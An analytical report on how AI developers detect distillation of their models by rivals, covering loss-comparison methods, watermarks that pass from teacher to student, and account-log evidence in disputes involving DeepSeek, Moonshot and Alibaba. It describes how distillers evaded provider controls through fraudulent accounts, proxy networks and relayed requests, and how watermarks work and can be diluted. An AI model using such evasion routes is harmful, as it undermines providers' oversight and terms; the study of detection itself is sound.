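| Gemma 3 12B assistant | Gemma 2 9B assistant | 0.037 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base and assistant | Gemma 2 27B, base and assistant | 0.007 for both |
| Gemma 2 9B base | Gemma 7B base | 0.002 |
| Four Llama models | Earlier Llama models | −0.008 to 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B assistant | Gemma 1.1 7B assistant | −0.073 |

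All four students had significantly positive gaps, but so did the three Gemma 3 controls. Rawat and colleagues argue that the size of the gap matters more here than its significance, since the smallest student gap is over 50% larger than the largest control gap.

The last row weakens that argument. The Gemma 2 9B assistant moved as far in the negative direction as any student moved in the positive one, without training on any o1 text. Ordinary changes between two generations can apparently shift this measure as much as distillation does. The students' gaps look clearer partly because the researchers compared each student with its exact starting point but had to compare the controls with an older generation. Investigators of a real case usually have to use an older generation too.

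The cause of the Gemma 3 gaps is unknown. Google trained Gemma 3 later than Gemma 2, so its training data may have included more o1-like text from the web, or more mathematics or non-English text. Google could also have trained it on o1's answers. The researchers chose models from American companies as controls, and they relied on legal limits to distillation between such companies for the teachers of their own student models. Musk's testimony about xAI and OpenAI shows that these limits are a weak guarantee. The test used only 100 prompts from one set, and the researchers describe it as a cue, not as evidence that can stand alone.

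### Does the method separate distillation from web contamination?

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions of a model have in common. If a developer built both versions on the same base model, they share the same pre-training web text, and the effects of that text should largely cancel. A fall in loss on one teacher's answers must then come from something the developer did afterwards. That could be distillation, but it could also be training on a public chatbot dataset or on answers that annotators pasted in from the teacher.

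If the later version has a newer base model, its crawl may contain more of the teacher's text, and this would lower the loss on the teacher's answers just as distillation would. A simplified model makes the problem clearer. Suppose the effects add up, so that for candidate k

score_k = D_k + W_k + G

D_k is the effect of training on the candidate's answers in post-training, W_k is the effect of its additional text on the web, and G is any change that makes all candidates' answers easier to predict. The margin between candidates 1 and 2 is then

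δ = (D₁ − D₂) + (W₁ − W₂)

The margin removes G, so a general increase in chatbot prose on the web should not produce a false detection. But it doesn't remove the difference between W₁ and W₂, so a popular chatbot whose text spreads faster than its rivals' could rank first without any distillation. This problem disappears when both versions share their pre-training data, because W₁ and W₂ are then zero.

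An investigator who has no such pair can estimate the web's effect from other developers' models. Suppose the margin in favour of teacher A is 0.12. If another company's two versions, trained on web crawls from about the same dates, have a margin of 0.09 in favour of A, web text could explain most of it. If several such pairs have no margin, web text is a much weaker explanation. One pair isn't enough, because its developer might have distilled A too. Rawat and colleagues did not make this comparison for the disputed models.

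### Choosing the earlier version

The subject model's base model has the advantage of exactly the same pre-training, but the results of comparing the two depend on what the developer did to the model between the two versions. Rawat and colleagues tried four references for their student models built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

| Reference model | Correct when Llama 3.3 was the teacher | Correct when GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher |
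|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the starting point | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 100% | 0% |

When the reference is a base model, the comparison covers the effects of all of Meta's own instruction training as well as the later distillation. That training presumably moved the student towards Llama's usual way of answering, which would favour Llama 3.3 whichever model was the true teacher. If so, the 100% in the last two rows is not a real success either.

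The result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is more encouraging because that model still worked as a reference despite being a different model from an earlier generation. But the result comes from only a few students of one model family. The best reference is the version of the model from just before the suspected distillation, which has the same pre-training and earlier post-training, but developers seldom release it.

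If the reference model has already learned from the teacher, the comparison misses that earlier distillation. When the SCOUT researchers re-tested with the R1-distilled model as the reference instead of the original model, the number of correct answers on mathematics fell from twelve to three. Ten of the twelve models had received no further R1 answers after that distillation, so they had no new distillation from R1 to detect.

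### Three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They call their results preliminary. The last column below is an inference from the models' training histories, not a finding of the paper.

| Subject model | Main reference model | Candidates ranked at or near the top | Could a newer crawl explain the ranking? |
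|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Not through pre-training, which both versions share |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes |
| GPT-OSS, two sizes | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes, as could almost any change since 2019 |

QwQ-32B is the best case. The model cards for *QwQ-32B* and *QwQ-32B-Preview* both list Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. Qwen released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Qwen released QwQ-32B that March. The base model predates R1, so its pre-training data can't have included R1's published answers. R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate.

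Several of the other candidates, including GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.5, came out after QwQ-32B, so it can't have been distilled from them. They are useful controls because their scores show how much closer a subject model can get to a candidate without training on its answers. If one of them had ranked first, the method would clearly have been measuring something other than distillation.

Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. Qwen's model card lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek used it heavily for R1. Two models rewarded for solving the same kinds of problems may develop similar ways of reasoning. The re-test of R1's descendants gives this some support. With the R1-distilled model as the reference, the method ranked R1 first for three of twelve descendants on each mathematics set, although only two of the twelve had trained on more R1 answers. So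 on each set, R1 came first for at least one descendant that had not trained on any new R1 text. With ten candidates, this could easily be chance, but it shows that a first place alone is weak evidence.

QwQ-32B's large lead on two prompt sets makes it fairly likely that R1's answers entered Qwen's post-training, unless Qwen added newer web text between the two versions. Qwen may not have collected the answers itself, since public datasets such as S1.1 also contain R1's solutions.

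The result for DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker because the reference is DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a smaller and older base model with its own pre-training. The comparison therefore includes the effects of OpenAI answers in the web data used to train V3-Base, R1's actual base model, along with everything DeepSeek did in post-training. V3-Base would have been a better reference because it would have removed the effects of the web data, though not those of R1's reinforcement learning.

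Reasoning models also have an advantage in this comparison. R1 was trained to reason at length and DeepSeek-MoE-16B was not, so any long, exploratory solution should score as more familiar under R1 than under the older model. Both o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview write such solutions. However, Rawat and colleagues had only summaries of o1's reasoning, which they note lowers its scores, so its high rank is still some evidence of distillation.

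On the character test, R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the students distilled from o1. A value so far outside the tested range is hard to interpret. It may reflect heavy use of o1's text, but changes in base model, training data and language coverage could also produce a large gap. In the Gemma controls, much smaller changes between generations moved the measure noticeably. The character test therefore adds little to the wider case against DeepSeek.

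For GPT-OSS, the researchers had no suitable earlier version, so they used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and warned that it is unlikely to be a reliable reference. GPT-2 XL dates from before modern chatbots, so the comparison includes every change in the web and in OpenAI's training methods over about six years. When they used the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the reference, the character gap for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.83 to 0.32. This is probably because the two GPT-OSS models share much of their training, but that would also cancel a real signal from o1 if both had learned from it.

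Rawat and colleagues suggest that R1 is at the top of GPT-OSS's list because o1 may have influenced R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS alike, not because OpenAI distilled a Chinese model. That is plausible, since OpenAI could train on its own model's reasoning, which the method doesn't have access to. But other rankings can have similar explanations. For example, a shared ancestor or shared web data can put o1 near the top of R1's list.

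OpenAI has an interest in these questions because it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and the paper reports possible signs of such distillation. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, and the acknowledgements list gifts from OpenAI, Ai2 and Apple. The researchers have published their code and stated the weaknesses of the references, so others can check the results. The R1 test should not be given much weight until an independent group has repeated it with V3-Base.

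All three cases also differ from the validation tests, in which each student had a single teacher and distillation was the last stage of training. If a developer had one model write the answers and another rewrite them, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify as the teacher.

### Methods that use the model's weights

In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to detect distillation without an earlier version of the student. They assume the investigator has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers. For image classifiers, they use the weights to train a generator that produces artificial images the student classifies confidently. They then show these images to each candidate and choose the one whose probabilities are closest to the student's.

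With 100 images, this comparison identified the right teacher 87% of the time among four candidates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and 75% of the time among three on ImageNet, a larger collection. A similar comparison reached 100% accuracy for ten image generators distilled from three teachers when it used 50 or more generated images. Shi and colleagues left language models to future work.

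Their training also compared the student classifier's output directly with the teacher's, which differs from how chatbots are usually distilled. When the teacher's output made up less than half of the training signal, the student could be as far from its teacher as from an unrelated model, and the method could fail. Mixing a teacher's answers with a lot of other data might cause the same problem for a chatbot.

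In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the structure of mixture-of-experts language models to compare a suspected teacher and student. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers record which experts a model uses for each subject and which pairs it tends to use together, then measure how closely these patterns match between teacher and student, allowing for the arbitrary numbering of experts.

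The teacher was R1, which the researchers treated as a closed model. To get routing patterns for it, they trained a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, to imitate R1's answers to 280 prompts. The students were 18 versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. For each of nine datasets on programming, mathematics, science and riddles, the researchers trained one version with R1's help and one without. The method was tested on whether it picked the distilled version from each pair.

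The reported accuracy was 94% using the students' own routing patterns, and 100% after also training an imitation of each student. The 94% is an average over four subject groups of unequal size. The method was right on eight of the nine pairs, or 89%. A text-only classifier was right on seven, so the advantage of using routing patterns is only one or two pairs.

The experiment was also easier than a real investigation. The method relied on the fact that exactly one model in each pair had learned from R1, and it never had to choose between teachers or return "neither". The undistilled versions had no training on R1's answers, so the experiment didn't test whether the method would mistake a web-contaminated model for a distilled one.

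The test could probably mistake web contamination for distillation, at least in the version that reached 100%. Li and colleagues argue that distillation passes on a teacher's internal patterns of computation, but in that version both imitations learned only from the original models' answers, so any information about R1 had to come through the text. If a model had learned to write like R1 from web text, its imitation could well show the same routing patterns.

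## Signals planted in a teacher's output

The tests described so far rely on traces that a teacher leaves by accident. A provider can also leave a trace on purpose by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice, to the text its model writes. It can then look for the same pattern in a rival's model.

Text watermarks are already in commercial use, including SynthID in Google's Gemini. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to make AI output machine-detectable since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. United Nations University reports that Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since that date, in all countries and across its chat, coding and API products. These marks are meant to identify AI-written text, but they can also reveal that another developer trained on it.

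### How a mark passes from teacher to student

1. The provider chooses a secret key. Before the teacher writes each token, software combines the key with the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, say half, as a "green list". The list changes with the context, and nobody without the key can tell which tokens are on it.
2. The software slightly raises the green tokens' scores. If they had a combined probability G, adding δ to their scores changes it to

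G′ = G·e^δ / (G·e^δ + 1 − G)

3. A developer trains a student on the marked answers. In contexts like those in its training data, the student picks up part of the preference for green tokens.
4. The provider collects many of the student's token choices, recomputes the green list for each one and counts how many are green.

With δ = 1, a 50% chance of a green token becomes 73%, but a 1% chance becomes only 2.7%. The watermark therefore appears mainly where several words are plausible.

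If the student never trained on marked text, its share of green tokens should be close to γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. For N tokens, the test statistic is

z = (green tokens − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

A tester can detect even a faint excess of green tokens by counting enough tokens. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 5,150 of 10,000 tokens are green. The expected number is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so z is 3 and the p-value is about 0.0013. The same share, 51.5%, among 100,000 tokens gives a z of 9.5 and a p-value of about 10⁻²¹.

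### The 2024 experiment

In 2020, researchers showed that altered images can leave a detectable trace in a classifier trained on them, and called such data "radioactive". *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary text watermarks have the same effect on language models trained on the text.

"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" used Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. At each token, the watermark favored a pseudorandom quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25) by adding 3 to those tokens' logits (δ = 3). The student, Llama 1 7B, was then fine-tuned for three passes on mixtures in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100% of the data was watermarked. The watermark had little effect on the student's benchmark scores.

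| What the tester has | Student's weights available | Chat access only |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the developer collected | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Only new answers from the same teacher | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

The bottom row shows the advance over membership tests on unmarked text, which require the tester to have the same answers the developer collected. A tester with the student's weights can feed it marked text and check which token it would write next at each point. A tester with only chat access has to collect the student's own answers, which took on the order of 10,000 queries.

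The count can falsely suggest that a student trained on marked text if the student merely copies marked phrases from the tester's prompt. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude such copying, a student that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Once they excluded it, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Later training can weaken a planted mark, as it can other traces of a teacher.

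### Marks designed for distillation

An ordinary watermark reaches the student only as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to choose the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. They use a small stand-in model, since they don't know what the student will be. If the stand-in gives token t a probability qₜ, and all green tokens together a probability L, the change to a green token's score is proportional to

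qₜ(1 − L)

With L = 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this method gave a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a uniform boost that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount.

Strong marks still reduced the teacher's accuracy. In a test with partly marked data, Xu and colleagues used settings at which the teacher solved only 52% of the problems with their method and 47% with the uniform boost. They suggest that a provider would mark outputs only for streams of requests it suspects are being used for distillation.

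Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, avoid favouring any token on average. Their key assigns each possible next token v a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1, and the teacher writes the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the teacher gives that token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Their values are 0.32 and 0.57, so the teacher writes the less likely one. Over many keys, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

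TextSeal switches at random between two keys, because a single key would make the teacher give the same answer every time it got the same prompt. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality. When the researchers distilled a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into a small Qwen model, using about 2,400 worked solutions, the test for the signal gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. This was the easiest case for a tester, who had both the student's weights and the exact solutions it had trained on.

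With only the student's answers to new questions, detection is much harder. The best results so far come from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*. They have the teacher answer the same prompts under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that no product uses. For each set of answers, they calculate how training on it would change the weights of a small open model, and they do the same for the suspected student's answers. After removing the changes that unmarked models have in common, they rank the keys by how closely each one matches the student. If b of M decoys match at least as well as the real key, then

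p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

They tested 1,200 students built from 24 different models. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the method caught 79% of them when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older counting test caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

Detection also depends on the subject the tester asks about. In one test, all the students had learned mathematics from the teacher. With a three-token mark and a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 83% of them on problems from the same collection, but only 10% on GSM8K and 1% on ordinary chat, the rate expected by chance.

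### Planted habits and hidden signatures

A mark can be a habit rather than a pattern in the choice of tokens. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained 63 small students under various conditions. Students built on Gemma picked up the habit at 89% of the teacher's rate, compared with 81% for OLMo and 45% for Qwen. Students also picked it up when only about a fifth of the answers contained it. In a small study, 20 people rated the marked answers about the same as ordinary ones.

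Anyone can use chat to check whether a model has a planted habit, such as asking follow-up questions. But this habit is weaker evidence of distillation than a secret pattern, because many unrelated assistants also ask follow-up questions.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's visible reasoning so that students inherit a signature, and report essentially no false alarms. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) builds a mark into the teacher's weights, so that even a stolen copy of the teacher writes marked text. Its test flagged 79% of the texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from one marked teacher and 81% with another, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers.

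*How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, ties the signature to neurons in the teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers picked neurons that fire between 1% and 50% of the time and gave each a secret key, a pattern of small increases and decreases across 256 randomly chosen tokens. They fine-tuned the teacher to shift its probabilities by that pattern whenever the neuron fired, with a penalty for changing anything else. Then they distilled the teacher into Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared how well this student matched the real key with how well it matched 1,000 random keys.

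The student passed the paper's threshold when it learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, which a chat service doesn't normally reveal. When it learned from text alone, as a rival would, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after correcting for the unmarked teacher's tendencies, and neither met the threshold. The result is suggestive at best, because the test used only one small student from the teacher's own model family.

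Most objections in the comments were about fairness. Some readers defended distillation by arguing that AI companies had themselves learned from other people's work. One thought distillation was so hard to stop that selling a model's answers is practically the same as selling its weights a few months later. These objections don't affect what a detected mark would prove.

### What a detected mark proves

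A very low p-value rules out chance. It also rules out a general resemblance between chatbots, because training on ChatGPT's text would not make a model more likely to choose the tokens that Claude's key favours. A mark is therefore much better evidence of the teacher's identity than style is.

A teacher's mark in a student's output does not by itself establish deliberate distillation. Chang and colleagues reason that a student's answers can depend on the key only through distillation, which was true in their experiments because the marked text existed nowhere else. But Anthropic explains that its watermark stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it, so a crawler that collects the page also collects the mark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a model trained on scraped web pages that has memorised another model's marked output, and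 treats this as strong evidence of distillation, even though the scraping is an innocent explanation for the mark.

A teacher's mark can appear in text the teacher didn't write. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a mark may appear when Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. An annotator who asks Claude to correct the grammar in their own answer could therefore put the mark into a developer's fine-tuning data.

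The p-value doesn't give the likelihood ratio for distillation against web contamination. Suppose a test detects the mark in 80% of distilled models. If it also detects the mark in 5% of models with only web contamination, the likelihood ratio is 16. If that 5% is instead 60%, the ratio is only about 1.3, however small the p-value.

Running the same test on the base model, where one is available, would help show whether the marked text arrived in pre-training or post-training.

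### Diluted web text and concentrated fine-tuning data

Web contamination should normally leave a weaker watermark signal than deliberate distillation. Under the earlier rough assumptions, one popular teacher might supply 1% of a new crawl, and less than 1% would be watermarked because much of the teacher's text is older than the watermark. A distiller's fine-tuning data could all be watermarked.

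The fine-tuning experiments suggest that this difference matters. With a three-token mark, the method in *Watermark Basins* did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples were marked, but detected over 90% of student models when 75% of the examples were marked. In the 2024 experiment, detection required 5 to 10% of the examples to be marked when the tester lacked the original answers. This low sensitivity is useful in a dispute because marked text spread thinly through web data probably wouldn't trigger the test, so a positive result would be evidence of a concentrated source.

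Those percentages are shares of a small fine-tuning set, however, and may not carry over to pre-training. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) made the nearest measurement for pre-training in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They had a model reword three sets of test questions with a watermark, then inserted the questions at intervals while pre-training one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens. For one set of about 112,000 tokens, the p-value was 10⁻³ after four insertions, about 10⁻⁵·⁵ after eight and below 10⁻¹² after sixteen.

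Four insertions made up less than 0.01% of the training text, so dilution alone doesn't make a mark undetectable. But the testers had the exact questions, and the model had seen them repeatedly. The same method might detect a chatbot answer that many sites have copied, but it might miss millions of different answers that the model saw only once each.

Nobody seems to have directly compared a model trained on a crawl containing scattered marked text with one trained on answers collected from the same teacher, keeping the rest of the training the same. Comparing p-values across the existing experiments is no substitute, because p-values depend on how many tokens the tester counts. The excess of green tokens over the share expected by chance is a better measure. In the pre-training study, a 53% share of green tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ with 5,000 tokens and about 10⁻³⁹ with 47,000.

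### Marks tied to one account

A provider could avoid much of this ambiguity by giving each account its own watermark key. If a student model's output showed an excess of the watermark signal for one suspected account's key but not for other accounts' keys, general web text would be an unlikely source. A mark used only in unpublished answers would also point to direct collection, though, as with a membership test, the answers could have leaked or come through a data contractor.

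Testing many keys requires a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of falsely accusing any of 10,000 accounts at 1%, each key has to reach a p-value of 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million. A tester can reach that threshold by counting enough tokens, but the ranking method would need 999,999 decoy keys, and the teacher would have to answer the prompts under every one. If a distiller used many accounts, each key would also mark only a small part of the training data, unless the provider had already linked the accounts from their traffic and given them a shared key.

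Published distillation experiments seem to have used one key, or one fixed pair, for all of a teacher's answers. *CLMTracing* (2025) uses user-level marks, but puts them into copies of a programming model before the owner distributes them, so that a misused copy can be traced to its user. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* suggests marking suspected request streams, but didn't test whether such a mark can single out an account.

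### What marking costs, and who can check it

A provider has to add the mark before anyone collects the answers. Anthropic's marking began in August 2026, too late to help with the disputes over DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that the European rules do not require providers to mark old text, and that they gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Axios reports that OpenAI's watermarking focuses on images and audio, so there may be no text mark to look for when ChatGPT is the suspected teacher.

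A watermark can make a model's answers to the same prompt less varied, even if it leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. This matters to users who generate many answers and keep the best, or who want a range of ideas.

Outsiders can't run the test without the key or a service that uses it for them. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and independent researchers. A provider can't safely publish an ordinary key, because anyone who had it could write text that carries the mark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* proposes separate public keys that let people verify a mark but not forge one.

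As long as the keys are secret, the provider making the accusation usually runs the test on its own evidence. If it tried 1,000 keys on an innocent model, it would expect about one to reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance. The result would be more convincing if the provider deposited the key with an independent party before the suspected model came out, and that party ran the test once.

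## Account logs and developers' statements

The company that runs a teacher model can look for its mark in a rival's output and check its own records of which accounts queried the model, what they asked and when. The accused developer has records of what went into its training data. Outsiders usually see only what each side decides to publish.

### The disclosures of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

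| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | What tied the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

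Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The quick switch is limited evidence of distillation, because a reseller's customers or a company testing its rivals would also want the newest model. It would be stronger evidence if the same prompts had moved in the same proportions, but Anthropic didn't report whether they had.

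Google Threat Intelligence Group had published a similar account eleven days earlier. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning, so the figure counts attempts rather than useful training examples. Google blames companies and researchers around the world for such campaigns but names none of them, so outsiders have no suspected model to test. That month, according to Just Security, OpenAI made its own accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee.

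### Other reasons for heavy traffic

A developer may query a rival's model to benchmark it, to test a product against it, to write code with it or to resell access. Volume alone does not separate these uses from distillation. Suppose a company runs 50 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each and samples every answer five times:

50 × 1,000 × 5 = 250,000 exchanges

That is more than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. But Rawat and colleagues distilled each of their student models on about 1,000 answers, so 150,000 would also be enough for distillation. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are hard to explain as benchmarking.

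The content of the prompts is more informative. Benchmark questions come from known collections, which the provider can search for, and the same questions should reappear each time the company tests a new model. Someone collecting training data wants many different tasks within a few valuable skills. Anthropic reports that prompts built on one template arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's traffic also included requests for the step-by-step reasoning behind completed answers, which benchmark testing does not require.

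Traffic from resold access should look more like ordinary use, covering many unrelated subjects and following people's working hours. But distillers buy access from resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. An investigator therefore has to attribute requests individually, because an account's traffic could include other people's conversations.

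Ordinary programming can also add a lot to the count, since an AI agent may exchange dozens of messages with a model in a single task. The US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development as well as distillation. The advisory advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. Both are good signs of automation or account sharing, but a reseller's accounts would also show them.

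### From collected answers to a trait

Even when the logs identify the collector correctly, there are two more steps to the claim that a particular trait came from the teacher.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collected the teacher's answers | Volume and content of the queries | Nothing, unless the provider shares the logs |
| A particular developer was responsible | Payments, IP addresses, metadata, timing | Release dates and public roadmaps |
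| The developer trained on the answers | Training records, membership tests, watermarks | Some of it, if they have the weights and the collected answers |
| A given trait came from those answers | The same model trained without them | Indirect signs, such as a comparison with an earlier version |

In its February disclosure, Anthropic gives evidence for the first two claims and mostly infers the third from the kind of prompts used. A developer can collect answers but discard them, perhaps because they didn't improve the model.

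A teacher can also influence a model without supplying any of its training text. Some of DeepSeek's queries had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student is then not trained on anything Claude wrote, so tests of style or membership could find no trace of Claude even though the logs were accurate.

For the last step, the provider can at least check whether the collected answers contain the trait and were collected early enough. Anthropic could search the answers Moonshot collected for places where Claude gives its own name. Finding many from before Kimi K2.5's training ended would strengthen the case that the model calls itself Claude because of Moonshot's queries. Finding none would weaken the case only somewhat, since a teacher's name can survive cleaning. The February disclosure gives no start date for Moonshot's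 campaign.

Providers could let others test the third claim. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K2.5, so if Anthropic supplied a random sample from the logs, an independent group could run the membership test for unpublished answers on that model.

### Evidence of training in the logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, accuses seven Chinese laboratories and goes further than the February disclosure. It states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established this for each version or how much of the data came from Claude.

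Some of the new evidence covers training itself, because the accused developers had used Claude to help with it. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. It had bought some of the transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. Claude's logs would not show SenseTime collecting those answers, but they did show how it was using them.

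Zhipu used Claude to clean captured reasoning for training its GLM models. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and says most of them were for this cleaning. So the number of exchanges can be much larger than the number of examples collected.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly sent customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same for some people using its models in coding tools. This traffic looks like resale in the logs, and it partly was, but Anthropic says both companies also saved exchanges for training.

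If the account is right, the relaying also undermines behavioural tests. Someone who questions "Kimi" through Moonshot's own service may be getting answers from Claude, which would correctly call itself Claude and write in its own style. Investigators should therefore run the downloaded weights whenever they are available.

### Checking one disclosure against another

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba rose sharply over the summer. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) cites a letter to US senators dated 10 June, in which Anthropic reported about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

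The periods overlap, so the figures needn't conflict. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came in the 56 days after 5 June:

(151 − 28.8) / 56 ≈ 2.2 million a day

This is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but traffic would have had to stay close to that level for eight weeks. Anthropic may instead have linked more accounts to Alibaba after the letter. The company doesn't explain the change, and some of the accounts it attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

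There is a more serious conflict between the American government's claims about Kimi K3 and Anthropic's September report. On 22 July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies' September advisory repeats that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. But Anthropic writes that only one of the misuse cases in its report involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the case it describes is Zhipu's. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models. The report covers only a selection of cases, so the agencies may have had other evidence, but Anthropic, which holds the logs, did not confirm the claim there.

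*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, posted on a personal account. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. These dates are good evidence against the claim that K3 learned most of its abilities from Fable 5, but they don't rule out a short round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers or the use of earlier Claude models. Other AI experts quoted in the article objected that the officials had offered no justification for the accusation.

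The advisory also contains an error about dates. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not in the period given. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download. These problems are a reason not to treat every entry as established, but they don't show that the campaigns were invented.

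### Who gains from each account

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In the February disclosure, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits because distilling on such a scale requires advanced chips. It adds that people who don't know about the distillation wrongly take the Chinese companies' progress as evidence that the limits don't work. Anthropic says it is publishing to make the evidence available, but it published mostly its conclusions, along with a prompt that approximates the real ones.

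The accused have an equally obvious interest in getting credit for their own engineering. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral practice. Only the first claim contradicts the logs, since someone could accept every number in Anthropic's disclosures and still argue that the conduct was acceptable.

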